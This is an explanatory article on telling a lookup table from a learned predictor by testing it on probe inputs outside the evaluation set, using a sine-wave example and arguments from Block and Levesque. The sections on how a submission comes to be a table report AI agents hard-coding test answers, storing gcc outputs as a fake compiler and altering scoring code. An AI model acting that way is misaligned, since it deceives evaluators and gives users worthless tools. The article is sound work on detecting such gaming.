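# Testing a submitted predictor on inputs outside its evaluation set

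## Stored tables, learned predictors and inputs outside the evaluation set

A predictor is a program that takes an input and estimates the correct output. For example, it might use the text and photographs in a pet advertisement to estimate how quickly somebody will adopt the animal. Developers build a learned predictor by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the known answers for a set of training examples. An evaluator then runs the finished program on other inputs, compares its outputs with the correct answers, and reports the share it got right. Machine-learning competitions and many benchmarks work this way, including benchmarks where the developer is an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code by itself).

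A program can get a perfect score on an evaluation set by computing each answer from the input or by looking it up in a stored table of the test inputs and their answers. Both kinds of program return the same outputs on those inputs, so even a finer scoring of the outputs would not distinguish them. To tell which kind it is, the evaluator has to inspect the program or test it on an input that isn't in the table.

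### Terms and a running example

In this example, the function to predict is sin(2πx), for x from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.25, falls through 0 at x = 0.5 to −1 at x = 0.75, and returns to 0 at x = 1. The evaluator scores programs at the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

- The *submission* is the program that someone hands in for evaluation and claims to be a learned predictor. Here it is a function f(x) whose author claims to have fitted it to samples of a sine wave.
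- An *evaluation input* is an input on which the evaluator computes the official score, such as 0.3.
- A *stored table* is a list of inputs with their answers, from which a submission reads its outputs instead of computing them. One row would pair 0.3 with 0.9511.
- A *fallback rule* is what a table-based submission does when an input is not in its table: return 0, say.
- A *probe* is an input outside the evaluation set that the evaluator puts to the submission to see what it returns, such as 0.35. Since 0.35 lies between two points of the regular grid, it is also an *off-grid input*.
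- An *interpolated input* is a probe inside the region that the evaluation inputs span. The midpoint of 0.3 and 0.4 is one.
- An *extrapolated input* is a probe outside that region, such as 1.2.
- The *reference answer* is the correct output at a probe, which the evaluator obtains independently of the submission. At 0.35 it is 0.8090, and any calculator will confirm it.
- The *tolerance* is the largest error at which an output still counts as correct. With a tolerance of 0.05, any output between 0.759 and 0.859 passes at 0.35.

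### Three submissions at 0.3 and at 0.35

Suppose three people hand in programs. The first program is only an exact-match table with 11 rows. The second has the same 11 rows plus a *nearest-neighbour fallback*, a rule that returns the answer stored for the closest input in the table.

The third is a fitted model: a polynomial of degree five whose author chose the coefficients by least squares, that is, so as to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible over a dense set of exact samples between 0 and 1. Writing v for π(2x − 1), it comes to

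f(x) = −0.98786v + 0.15527v³ − 0.005643v⁵.

Its worst error on the 11 evaluation inputs is about 0.016, at the two ends. All three programs therefore score 11 out of 11.

| Submission | Output at 0.3 | Output at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match table | 0.9511 | an error message, or a default such as 0 |
| Table with nearest-neighbour fallback | 0.9511 | 0.9511 |
| Fitted polynomial | 0.9509 | 0.8052 |
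| Reference answer | 0.9511 | 0.8090 |

At 0.3 the outputs agree to three decimal places. At 0.35 the exact-match table has no row, so it either stops with an error or returns its default, which here misses by 0.81. Because 0.35 is equally far from 0.3 and 0.4, the nearest-neighbour table has to break a tie. If it picks the lower point, it returns the answer for 0.3 and misses by 0.14, still well outside the tolerance. A denser table or a gentler fallback rule would miss by less. The polynomial misses by 0.004.

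The difference comes from how each program connects one input to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a table with one value per situation, two situations are unrelated unless they have exactly the same index, whereas a function with shared parameters applies what it learned about one to the other. The polynomial uses the same coefficients to compute its outputs at 0.3 and 0.35. In the exact-match table, the row for 0.3 affects only the output at exactly 0.3. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives 3 × 0.1 as 0.30000000000000004, so the table can fail to find its row for 0.3 if the evaluator generates the grid by multiplication. With a nearest-neighbour rule, the programmer explicitly adds some of the missing connection between inputs.

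### How a submission comes to be a table

The simplest way to get the evaluation answers is to read them. *EVILGENIE* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, tests AI coding agents in a setting that deliberately allows this. Each agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a solution template, a script that runs the tests, and a file with most of the test cases. The agent can copy the answers into its code or submit a program that looks them up in the file at run time.

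Such leaks also happen by accident. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training teams of language-model agents on 147 task environments. They report that 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in the feedback text on a failed attempt.

A developer can also reconstruct answers that nobody disclosed. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, did this using only the scores reported by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The score was log-loss, which penalises a predicted probability according to how far it lies from the true label. Raising the predicted probability for one test case, with the others unchanged, improves the score if the label is "yes" and worsens it if the label is "no". Whitehill used this to work through the test set in small batches, reached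 a log-loss of 0.00000 and placed fourth among 848 contestants in the first stage of a cancer-screening competition.

Some domains are small enough to list in full. In modular addition, a standard test problem that Zhao (2026) discusses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With a and b each running from 0 to p − 1, there are only p² possible inputs, or 9,409 for p = 97. If a pair is missing from a lookup table, the table can't return an answer for it, but a program that implements the rule still can.

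A stored table can also score well on a large domain if the evaluation inputs are public and something else can supply the answers. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues used, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. The test programs were visible, as was gcc, an existing compiler. Without any leaked answers, one agent ran gcc on the test programs, stored the outputs, and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

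These openings are worth using because the reward depends on the score alone. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar table of compiler outputs, 2,900 lines long, and traces how it became the final submission. An automated search procedure asked an agent for successive versions of the compiler and chose among them by their results on the visible tests. An earlier version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of those tests. The table passed 97%, so the search selected it. The agent had written the table deliberately, but the search involved no intent and only compared the scores.

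Agents with both the opportunity and the incentive to submit a stored table don't always do so. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents a single test metric to improve and logged every file that the agents' training code opened. In the runs without scripted attacks, they recorded no attempt to read the held-out data during training, although the agents tried to alter the scoring code in half of the runs.

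### Why the difference matters to a user

The evaluator already has the answers to the evaluation inputs, but whoever adopts the program wants outputs for inputs that nobody has answered yet. A table's score on the evaluation set does not indicate how accurate it will be on those inputs.

Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes a Kaggle competition run by PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, to predict how quickly pets find homes. The site planned to turn the winning entry into a tool for shelters. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and took a $10,000 prize. Nine months after the competition closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, a volunteer who had placed sixth, was helping to build the winning entries into the website when he found that the first-placed program contained encoded answers for test pets. The team had used a real model but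 replaced its predictions with the stored answers for about one pet in ten, and had hidden the decoding in functions with generic names such as "process". Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.43 without the stored answers, placing it roughly 100th. The lower score is the relevant one for shelters, because the stored answers don't cover newly listed pets.

The contrast is starker for the compiler in *SpecBench*. On tests the agent had never seen, the table passed 0% and the discarded genuine compiler passed 43%. The genuine compiler would have been far more useful to a user, despite its lower evaluation score.

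A table serves the user as well as the rule does, however, if it covers every input the user will ever supply, as a complete list of 9,409 sums would. The claim that the program learned something would still be false, but the user would lose nothing. Problems arise when the table is smaller than the domain, as it usually is, and always is for a quantity like x that varies continuously.

### Tables, overfitting and contamination

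A deliberate table differs from overfitting and from contaminated training data, though each can leave a program with a score that it would not earn on new inputs. Overfitting can happen to honest developers when a flexible model fits chance features of its training examples. The worked notebook *Example: Polynomial Curve Fitting* demonstrates this on the same sine function, where a polynomial of degree nine passes through all ten noisy samples but swings away from the sine between them. The polynomial predicts badly, but it computes its output at every x, and the official score will reveal the fault if the evaluation inputs are separate from the training samples. Contamination means that the training data includes evaluation items, so the official score no longer reveals such faults reliably. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes agents that evaluated a model, read which test items it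 had failed, wrote training examples to cover those items, and evaluated again. This produces a real learned model with an inflated score. Contamination can also be unintentional. In a cricket-betting task, Zarov and colleagues saw bets win 61.8% of the time where a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%, which they consider consistent with the match results having been in the language model's original training text.

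Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents on one task often read the test labels and used them to choose among candidate models. Under the judging instructions, reading the labels was not in itself cheating, provided that the submitted solution did not incorporate the leak and did no better than chance on fresh data. A similar rule seems right for stored tables, because whether a program contains one depends on the program itself and not on what its author looked at. Choosing a model by its test labels can still inflate the official score, however. Gabor and colleagues likewise distinguish hard-coded answers from what they call heuristic solutions, such as a program that works out small cases properly and prints 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. Such a program is wrong in general,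 but it contains no list of test inputs.

Names also vary. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classes a program altered to be right "only for those exact inputs" as hard-coded output. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes this under "visible-test overfitting", even though it may involve no fitting. The term "memorization" can mislead too. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it as the discovery, during training, of patterns in the inputs that are unrelated to the labels. A table typed in by hand doesn't meet that definition because it involves no training.

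## Why unseen inputs separate a table from a predictor: the argument and its premises

An evaluation score measures a program's outputs only at the evaluation inputs. Suppose the function to predict is sin(100πx) and the evaluator tests programs at the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. At x = k/100, where k is a whole number, the function equals sin(kπ), which is 0, so a program that returns 0 for every input gets all 101 answers exactly right. Halfway between two neighbouring points, at x = (k + ½)/100, the function equals sin(kπ + π/2), which is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. The program still returns 0 there, so it misses by 1, which is twenty times the tolerance of 0.05 in the running example. On probes drawn at random between 0 and 1, it would be within tolerance only about 3% of the time, near the points where the function crosses zero.

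For any finite set of evaluation inputs, infinitely many functions have the same values at those inputs and different values elsewhere, an effect engineers call aliasing. In the running example, sin(2πx) and sin(2πx) + sin(10πx) are equal at all 11 evaluation inputs, but at x = 0.35 the first is 0.81 and the second is −0.19.

A good score on the grid is evidence about the outputs between grid points only if the evaluator also knows something that connects the two, for example that the program computes a single smooth formula. If the submission might be a table, the evaluator doesn't know that it computes such a formula.

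### The argument in four premises

By using probes, the evaluator measures the outputs in between directly. The argument that this exposes a table has four premises:

1. A table has no entry for an input that it does not store.
2. The submission's output for such an input comes from a fallback rule.
3. The fallback rule is wrong by more than the tolerance on a measurable share of probes.
4. A predictor as good as its author claims is right on most of the same probes.

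If all four premises are true, wrong answers on the probes are evidence that the submission is a table. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the error rates in premises 3 and 4 differ. Let t be the share of probes that a table would get wrong, and m the share that the claimed predictor would get wrong. If the evaluator draws the probes independently at random, each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of a table by t/m, and each right answer multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − m).

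In the running example, the 11-row table with a nearest-neighbour fallback misses about 60% of random probes between 0 and 1. If the submitter claims a predictor that misses at most 5%, each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the submission is the table by at least 12, and each right answer multiplies them by about 0.4. The table would get all ten of ten random probes right about once in ten thousand attempts, while the fitted polynomial gets every probe in the interval right.

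These odds compare a table with the predictor that the author described. They don't rule out other possibilities, such as a real model that predicts poorly. A submission that misses half its probes fails to support its author's claim either way, but the evaluator would need more evidence to conclude that it contains stored answers.

### Objections to each premise

Premise 1 is true by definition, but the evaluator doesn't know which inputs the table stores. A submitter who expects probes at the midpoints can add ten rows to the table in the running example and answer every probe correctly. Random probes make this harder. If a table stores N out of M equally likely inputs, the chance that it contains all n independent probes is (N/M)ⁿ. For addition modulo 97, a table with half of the 9,409 pairs would contain all ten random probes about once in a thousand attempts, while a table with every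 pair would always contain them.

Premise 2 can fail because a submission may have a better source of answers than a fallback rule. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays the first grandmaster's move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first. He has no table, and he can respond well to positions he has never seen. A fake compiler could do the same by passing each new program to gcc. The evaluator can prevent this by running the submission without network access or other installed programs. A submission can also contain a real model for the inputs its table lacks, as the winning entry in the pet-adoption competition did. Probes then measure that model's accuracy and may show nothing unusual except a lower score.

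Whether premise 3 is true depends on how steep the function is, how many rows the table has, and which fallback rule it uses. The submitter chooses the last two. The slope of sin(2πx) never exceeds 2π. If a table has 64 evenly spaced rows, every point between 0 and 1 is within 1/126 of a stored one, so a nearest-neighbour fallback is off by at most 2π/126, just under 0.05, and gets every probe in the interval right. For sin(100πx), which is fifty times steeper, the same guarantee takes about 3,100 rows, which is still a small file. However, the submitter has to get the extra answers from somewhere, so premise 3 is safest when the only answers available are the ones for the evaluation inputs, and those inputs are far apart relative to how quickly the function changes.

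Premise 4 fails if the evaluator tests inputs outside the region the author's claim covers. The author fitted the polynomial only between 0 and 1, so at x = 1.2 it returns −0.42, while the reference answer is 0.95. Some genuine predictors also fail inside the region, between grid points.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. If it is false, a table passes the test. The evaluator can check it by building a table from the evaluation answers, adding a fallback rule and counting the misses, but this only covers the tables and rules the evaluator thought of, and the submitter may have used a better one. If premise 4 is false, an honest developer comes under suspicion, but the evaluator can find this out by training an honest model on the same data and running it on the same probes.

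### Block's conversation machine

The objection to premise 1 applies to any finite number of probes. Whether the evaluator uses fifty or fifty million, a table that contains the correct answer for each probe will pass.

Block used this fact to criticise the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His target was a definition based on the test, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to a sequence of verbal inputs, "whatever they may be". The last phrase covers every question the judge could have asked, including those the judge didn't ask.

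Block's counterexample is a machine that has this capacity but only searches a list. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, and some of these read as conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible. Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every such conversation, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

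The argument also covers inputs other than typed text. Block points out that an intelligent being could have senses that round off what they receive, so that a reading of 0.111… arrives as 0.11. There would then be only finitely many possible sequences of inputs in any fixed period, and programmers could in principle list them all. The same applies to x in the running example. Mathematically, x varies continuously, but a computer using the standard double-precision format can represent only about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ numbers between 0 and 1, so a table could in principle have a row for each.

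Pruss (2024) notes that someone who didn't know the answers could fill such a table at random and, with extraordinary luck, match everything a particular person would have said. A program could also pass probes by luck, but the chance quickly becomes negligible as the number of probes grows. A program that guesses at random between −1 and 1 lands within 0.05 of a typical reference answer about one time in twenty, and its chance of doing so on ten probes in a row is about one in ten trillion.

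Correct outputs therefore can't logically prove that a program computes its answers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Similarly, an evaluator could completely settle whether a program computes its answers only by inspecting the program.

Block's example also shows what a table needs in order to pass. He compares his machine with a two-way radio, which can give sensible replies because the person at the other end hears each question before answering it. The conversation machine's programmers finish their work before the judge begins, so they have to prepare for everything the judge might say, even though the judge will say very little of it. Similarly, a submitter who knows the fifty probes in advance needs fifty extra rows, but one who doesn't know them needs a row for every input the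 evaluator might choose, or a fallback rule that makes up for the missing rows. The evaluator should therefore freeze the submission before drawing the probes.

### Levesque's count

Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large to build. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was criticising a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample can refute. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help a submitter. Somebody has built the submitted file, so a table that nobody could build can't explain its outputs.

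The computer scientist Hector Levesque worked out the size problem for a much simpler task in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagines a person who can't add, in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum. The book, which Levesque calls Book A, has ten billion chapters, each chapter has ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose the chapter, the second to choose the section, and so on until the twentieth number leads to an entry containing the sum.

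Each question fits easily on one page, but there are 10¹⁰ choices at each of the twenty levels, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque allows 10¹⁰⁰ atoms for the universe, well above the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰, and every atom would still have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums.

A book with only some of the sums would almost always fail on a single random list of twenty numbers. Levesque considers one with 10²⁰ entries, which he took to be about the largest anyone could build. The probability that it contains a randomly chosen list is 10²⁰/10²⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸⁰. This is (N/M)ⁿ from above with a single probe.

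Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, makes a similar calculation for conversation. He assumes a speaking rate of 200 words per minute and 5 bits per word, or about 16.7 bits per second. Each additional second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or roughly 100,000. A memory the size of the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume (a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), could hold the table for a conversation of up to 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds. These figures depend on the assumed rate of speech, but because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, even a large increase in storage would add very little time.

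Levesque also describes a book that works, Book B. It has a ten-by-ten grid of single-digit sums and a few procedures for adding each column of digits, writing down the last digit of the result and carrying the rest to the next column. It is the size of a pamphlet and handles all 10²⁰⁰ lists. Levesque argues that somebody who memorises and follows Book B is really adding, even if they have never heard of addition.

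Book B also contains a table, with 100 entries. It differs from Book A because the person takes the input apart, looks up the pieces and combines the results, so every answer draws on the same 100 entries. A learned predictor may likewise store numbers and look some of them up without being a stored table.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes critics making a similar reply about conversation. If a compact, efficient program could pass the Turing test, its small size would need an explanation, and the critics suggest that it must represent concepts and have some ability to reason. A submission's size is therefore part of the evidence. Correct answers on random probes are stronger evidence against a lookup table when they come from a 10-kilobyte program than from a 10-terabyte one, because the smaller program has less room for stored answers.

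Levesque's argument supports the conclusion that the program computes the sums rather than looking them up, but a claim that it learned to do so needs other evidence. Somebody wrote Book B by hand, and a handwritten formula can get every probe right without any training.

### McDermott's reply to Block

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, accepts for the sake of argument that Block's table could exist, and asks whether it would have to be unintelligent. He estimates that an exhaustive table for an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, and insists that the table must be exhaustive. Block had suggested that programmers might shrink it with tricks, but McDermott answers that no known tricks come close to the necessary reduction, and that finding better ones would amount to serious research in artificial intelligence.

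McDermott then considers where the table's entries would come from. If writers had imagined all of Aunt Bertha's replies, the judge would in effect be talking to the writers after a delay, so he excludes that case. He starts instead with an ordinary program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and supposes it is intelligent. Programmers sometimes make a program faster by loop unrolling, which replaces a repeated instruction with several copies written one after another. Since the conversation has to end after an hour, a long series of similar changes could turn the whole program into a finite tree of "if the judge types this, reply with that", which is equivalent to Block's table. None of the changes alters the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no point at which it would stop being intelligent. The table might therefore be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program.

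This shows that a table isn't necessarily the product of a trivial process. It is less convincing as an argument that the finished table is itself intelligent, because small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step marks the boundary. McDermott stresses that the changes are mechanical and don't require thinking beings to make them. But it is hard to see how anyone could fill in the final replies without doing the computations the original model would have done during the conversation. If so, a defender of Block can still say that the table only repeats the results of earlier thinking, as it would if writers had filled it.

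The dispute matters for submissions because a table can come from honest learning. A developer could train a neural network on addition modulo 97, run it on all 9,409 input pairs, and submit the list of outputs. Probes couldn't distinguish this table from the network, since both give the same output for every possible input. An evaluator who cares which one they received needs to look at the file or ask for the training records.

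### Where the size argument lapses

The size argument works only if a complete lookup table would be too large to fit in the submission. The table below gives the number of possible inputs for several tasks and the storage their answers would need. It assumes the smallest whole number of bytes per answer, or eight bytes for double-precision numbers.

| Task | Possible inputs | Storage for the answers |
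|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers modulo 97 | 9,409 | 9.4 kilobytes |
| Add two six-digit numbers | 10¹² | 3 terabytes |
| Compute sin(2πx) for every double-precision x from 0 to 1 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 37 exabytes |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 500 exabytes |
| Add twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | more than the universe could hold |

(An exabyte is a million terabytes.)

Levesque accepts that his argument doesn't apply to adding two ten-digit numbers, because a table of 10²⁰ sums is physically possible. Someone could look up the right sum in such a table without knowing how to add. Larger tables also become practical as storage gets cheaper. In 2009 Levesque wrote that ordinary computers would have a hard time storing the sums of two six-digit numbers, but that table takes about 3 terabytes, which now fits on a single consumer hard disk. For an evaluation, the relevant limit is the maximum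 size of a submission. If that is one gigabyte, a complete table for six-digit addition is about 3,000 times too large.

In a very small domain, a size limit strict enough to exclude a lookup table can also exclude an honest developer's model. A simple neural network for addition modulo 97 might have 194 inputs (one for each possible value of each number), 100 internal units and 97 outputs. Its roughly 29,000 adjustable weights would take up 116 kilobytes at four bytes each, about twelve times the size of the complete table.

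The evaluator can also make a large domain small by accident. If every probe for the sine function has three decimal places, there are only 1,001 possible inputs between 0 and 1, and a table can hold them all. The same happens if the evaluator draws the probes from a public collection of test cases. A table only has to cover the inputs the evaluator might use, and the submitter may be able to list those even when the full domain is enormous.

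A fallback rule also weakens the size argument. The figures above are for tables that store every input, but the 64-row table for sin(2πx) answers all 4.6 × 10¹⁸ double-precision inputs within the tolerance, because the function changes slowly enough that the answer stored for a nearby input will do. Exact addition modulo 97 has no such shortcut, since increasing one of the numbers by 1 always changes the answer. Counting the possible inputs therefore rules out a table only if the answers stored for other inputs are of little help.

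## Choosing the probe points and getting the right answers there

In the running example, 0.35 is a good probe because the fitted polynomial gives the correct output there and both tables give wrong ones. Many other inputs outside the evaluation set work less well, and the evaluator also has to find the correct output at whatever point they choose.

### Five ways to choose a probe

The simplest probe is an evaluation input with a slight change, such as 0.301 instead of 0.3. An exact-match table has no row for 0.301, so it fails. The polynomial returns 0.9489, which is within the tolerance of the reference answer, 0.9491. But a table that falls back to the nearest neighbour, or that rounds its input to one decimal place before the lookup, returns 0.9511, which is also within the tolerance. Slight changes therefore catch only the simplest tables. They take little work, though, because the correct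 answer hardly changes on a smooth function, so the evaluator can reuse the answer already recorded for the original input.

Midpoints between neighbouring inputs are harder for a table. With its nearest-neighbour fallback, the 11-row table gets eight of the ten midpoints wrong. It passes at 0.25 and 0.75, where the sine curve reaches its maximum and minimum and the stored answers on both sides are within 0.049 of the correct one. A submitter can store the midpoints too, so it is safer to use a random position near the middle of each interval, such as 0.3417, which is almost as far from the stored inputs and much harder to guess.

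The evaluator can also probe the centres of the largest gaps in the evaluation set. If the inputs are evenly spaced on a line, these are the midpoints between neighbours, but evaluation inputs are often uneven. If they were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the first probe would go at 0.65. A nearest-neighbour fallback is usually at its worst there, but so is an honest model if its training data has the same gap. Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022), in *Model predictivity assessment*, warn that errors at points far from the training data tend to show the worst case, so their plain average overstates a model's typical error. They correct for this by weighting the errors with a statistical model of how the error varies between known points.

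Fresh draws, such as newly listed pets, come from the process that will supply the program's real inputs. The share of correct outputs on them estimates the accuracy users will get. If the official evaluation inputs came from the same distribution, a model that doesn't rely on stored evaluation answers should score about the same on both sets, apart from sampling noise. However, some draws land very close to a stored input. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, describes this problem in surrogate models, fast learned predictors that replace slow simulations. Researchers often run a simulation at many closely spaced settings and withhold a random share of the runs for testing. Neighbouring runs are so similar that the test amounts to "interpolation between near-duplicates", and a nearest-neighbour table could also do well on it.

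Predictors of all kinds often fail beyond the evaluated range. At x = 1.2, the polynomial fails, and so does the nearest-neighbour table, which returns 0, its stored answer for x = 1. A wrong answer outside the range is therefore weak evidence of a table unless the author claimed that the program works there. A right answer is stronger evidence against one, because the answer stored for the edge of the range is usually wrong farther out. The evaluator should ask the author to state the intended range before drawing any probes.

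| Probe | Exact-match table | Table with nearest-neighbour fallback | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly perturbed evaluation input | Fails | Passes unless the answer changes abruptly | Passes |
| Midpoint of neighbouring inputs | Fails unless the submitter stored the midpoints | Fails where the function is steep, may pass where it is flat | Usually passes |
| Centre of a large gap | Fails | Usually fails | Passes if its training data covered the gap |
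| Fresh draw from the intended distribution | Fails, except on repeats of evaluation inputs | Depends on how close the draw is to a stored input | Scores about as well as on the evaluation inputs |
| Point beyond the evaluated range | Fails | Returns an answer from the edge, usually wrong | Often fails |

Fresh draws are a sensible default because their results are easy to interpret. Gap centres are a useful addition if a nearest-neighbour table would pass on many of the draws.

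### How far a probe can be from the stored inputs

Suppose the evaluation inputs form a regular grid with spacing h in d dimensions, with one dimension for each input variable. The centre of a grid cell differs from each corner by h/2 in every variable, so by Pythagoras's theorem its distance from the nearest grid point is

√(d × (h/2)²) = h√d/2.

For h = 0.25, the distance from the cell centre to the nearest grid point is 0.18 in two dimensions and 0.40 in ten. The midpoint of two neighbouring grid points is 0.125 from both of them in any number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, the cell centre is about three times as far from any stored answer as a midpoint is, and a nearest-neighbour rule must break a tie among 1,024 corners. A random point in the cell is typically h√(d/12) from the nearest corner, or 0.23 in ten dimensions.

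Greater distance makes a nearest-neighbour fallback less accurate only if the answer depends on many of the variables. If the answer depends on only one of the ten, offsets in the other nine add distance without adding error. The distance also depends on units, so a variable in metres will dominate one in kilometres unless the evaluator first puts both on a common scale.

A grid with five points per variable has 25 points in two dimensions and 9.8 million in ten, so evaluation sets with many variables usually consist of scattered points. The general measure of their largest gap is the fill distance, for which *Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces* (2023) gives the formula

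fill distance = max over x of (min over i of ‖x − xᵢ‖).

The fill distance is the largest distance from any possible input x to its closest evaluation input xᵢ. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) explains why it also matters for honest models. For a common family of models that pass exactly through their training points, the worst error is at most C × (fill distance)ᵖ × (a measure of how rough the function is), once the gaps are small enough. The constant C does not depend on where the points are, and p is larger for smoother models. This is only an upper limit, but it falls as the fill distance shrinks.

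The distinction between interpolated and extrapolated inputs is less useful when there are many variables. Researchers usually draw the boundary at the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the known points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that when there are more variables than points, a new point will almost never lie inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that a new point will almost certainly lie outside the hull of any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions.

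Nearly every fresh photograph would then be an extrapolated input. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but much closer to it than random data would. Lying outside the hull doesn't by itself make a fresh photograph an unfair probe of an honest image classifier. For such inputs, the distance to the nearest evaluation input is a better guide to how demanding a probe is.

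### Spreading the probes out

Random probes tend to cluster in some places and leave others empty. When statisticians choose which simulations to run, they avoid this problem with a space-filling design, a set of points spread evenly over a region.

A Latin hypercube of n points divides each variable's range into n equal intervals and places exactly one point in each. Deng and colleagues give an example with seven points and three variables. Each variable gets its own shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 7. Each number l becomes the coordinate (l − u)/7, where u is a new random number between 0 and 1. The first point has the numbers 4, 4 and 6, which become 0.521, 0.555 and 0.803. Seven independent random points would leave about a third of each variable's intervals empty on average.

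A Latin hypercube can still cover combinations of variables badly. Seven points along a diagonal satisfy the definition but leave most of the square empty, and the second and third variables in the example come close to this. Designs that maximise the smallest distance between points, or minimise the fill distance, cover the whole space but generally leave gaps in any few of the variables viewed alone, as *Active learning for efficiently training emulators of computationally expensive mathematical models* (2018) explains. Combining the two approaches is common. For example, *An Emulator for the Lyman-alpha Forest* (2018), a study of how gas between galaxies absorbs light, generates 10,000 random Latin hypercubes and keeps the one with the largest total distance between points and their closest neighbours.

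A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fall into the gaps between earlier ones. In one dimension, a common version starts with 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.375. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (Janssen, Branca and Buck, 2026) uses Sobol points to choose starting conditions for chemistry simulations with ten to 39 parameters, because Sobol points leave fewer clusters and holes than random points do. The evaluator can also add points later without making the spacing less even. But the sequence is public, so a submitter could store the answers for its first thousand points. To make those stored answers useless, the evaluator can add the same secret random number, say 0.137, to every point and subtract 1 from any result above 1. If there are several variables, each gets its own secret number.

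None of these designs takes the evaluation inputs into account. To find the gaps between those inputs, the evaluator can generate a large pool of Sobol points and repeatedly pick the one whose nearest evaluation input or earlier pick is farthest away. For this kind of method, Fekhari and colleagues cite a recommendation of 1,000d + 2n candidates for n points in d dimensions, or 10,100 for 50 probes in ten dimensions. The plain method picks too many points near the boundary of the region, so they test a version that also keeps points away from the boundary.

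They found that choosing the farthest points generally took more test points to get close to a model's true accuracy than two methods that also imitate the intended input distribution. Farthest points are therefore better for exposing a lookup table than for estimating accuracy. A submitter who knows the evaluation inputs could run the same method to find these points, so choosing at random from the farthest tenth of the candidates is safer.

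### Steep and curved regions

The error of a nearest-neighbour fallback is roughly the distance to the stored input times the slope of the function, so steep regions expose it best. A rule that blends neighbouring answers can follow a slope but is less accurate where the function bends. The sine curve is steep at 0.05 and bends most at 0.25. At 0.05, the nearest stored answer is off by about 0.3, while the average of the two neighbours is off by only 0.015. At 0.25, both are off by 0.049. An evaluator who doesn't know which fallback rule to expect should probe both where the function is steep and where it bends most.

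The known answers on a grid are enough to locate the function's bends. The second difference f(x − h) − 2f(x) + f(x + h) is close to zero where the function is nearly straight and large in magnitude where it bends sharply. With h = 0.1, it is 0 at x = 0.5 and −0.36 at x = 0.3.

With scattered inputs, the evaluator can remove one evaluation input at a time and predict its answer from the others. *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (2026) uses this check on a grid of settings for combining AI models. It withholds a random interior grid point, predicts its result by blending those of the remaining points, and repeats this 20 times for each dataset and method. The typical error was below 10% of the range of results in most cases and mostly between 10% and 20% in the others. In a case like this, stored answers predict their neighbours fairly well, so probes between grid points will expose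 a table only if the tolerance is tight. The larger errors occurred where the results fluctuated sharply, and an evaluator would want to put probes there if the fluctuations aren't just noise.

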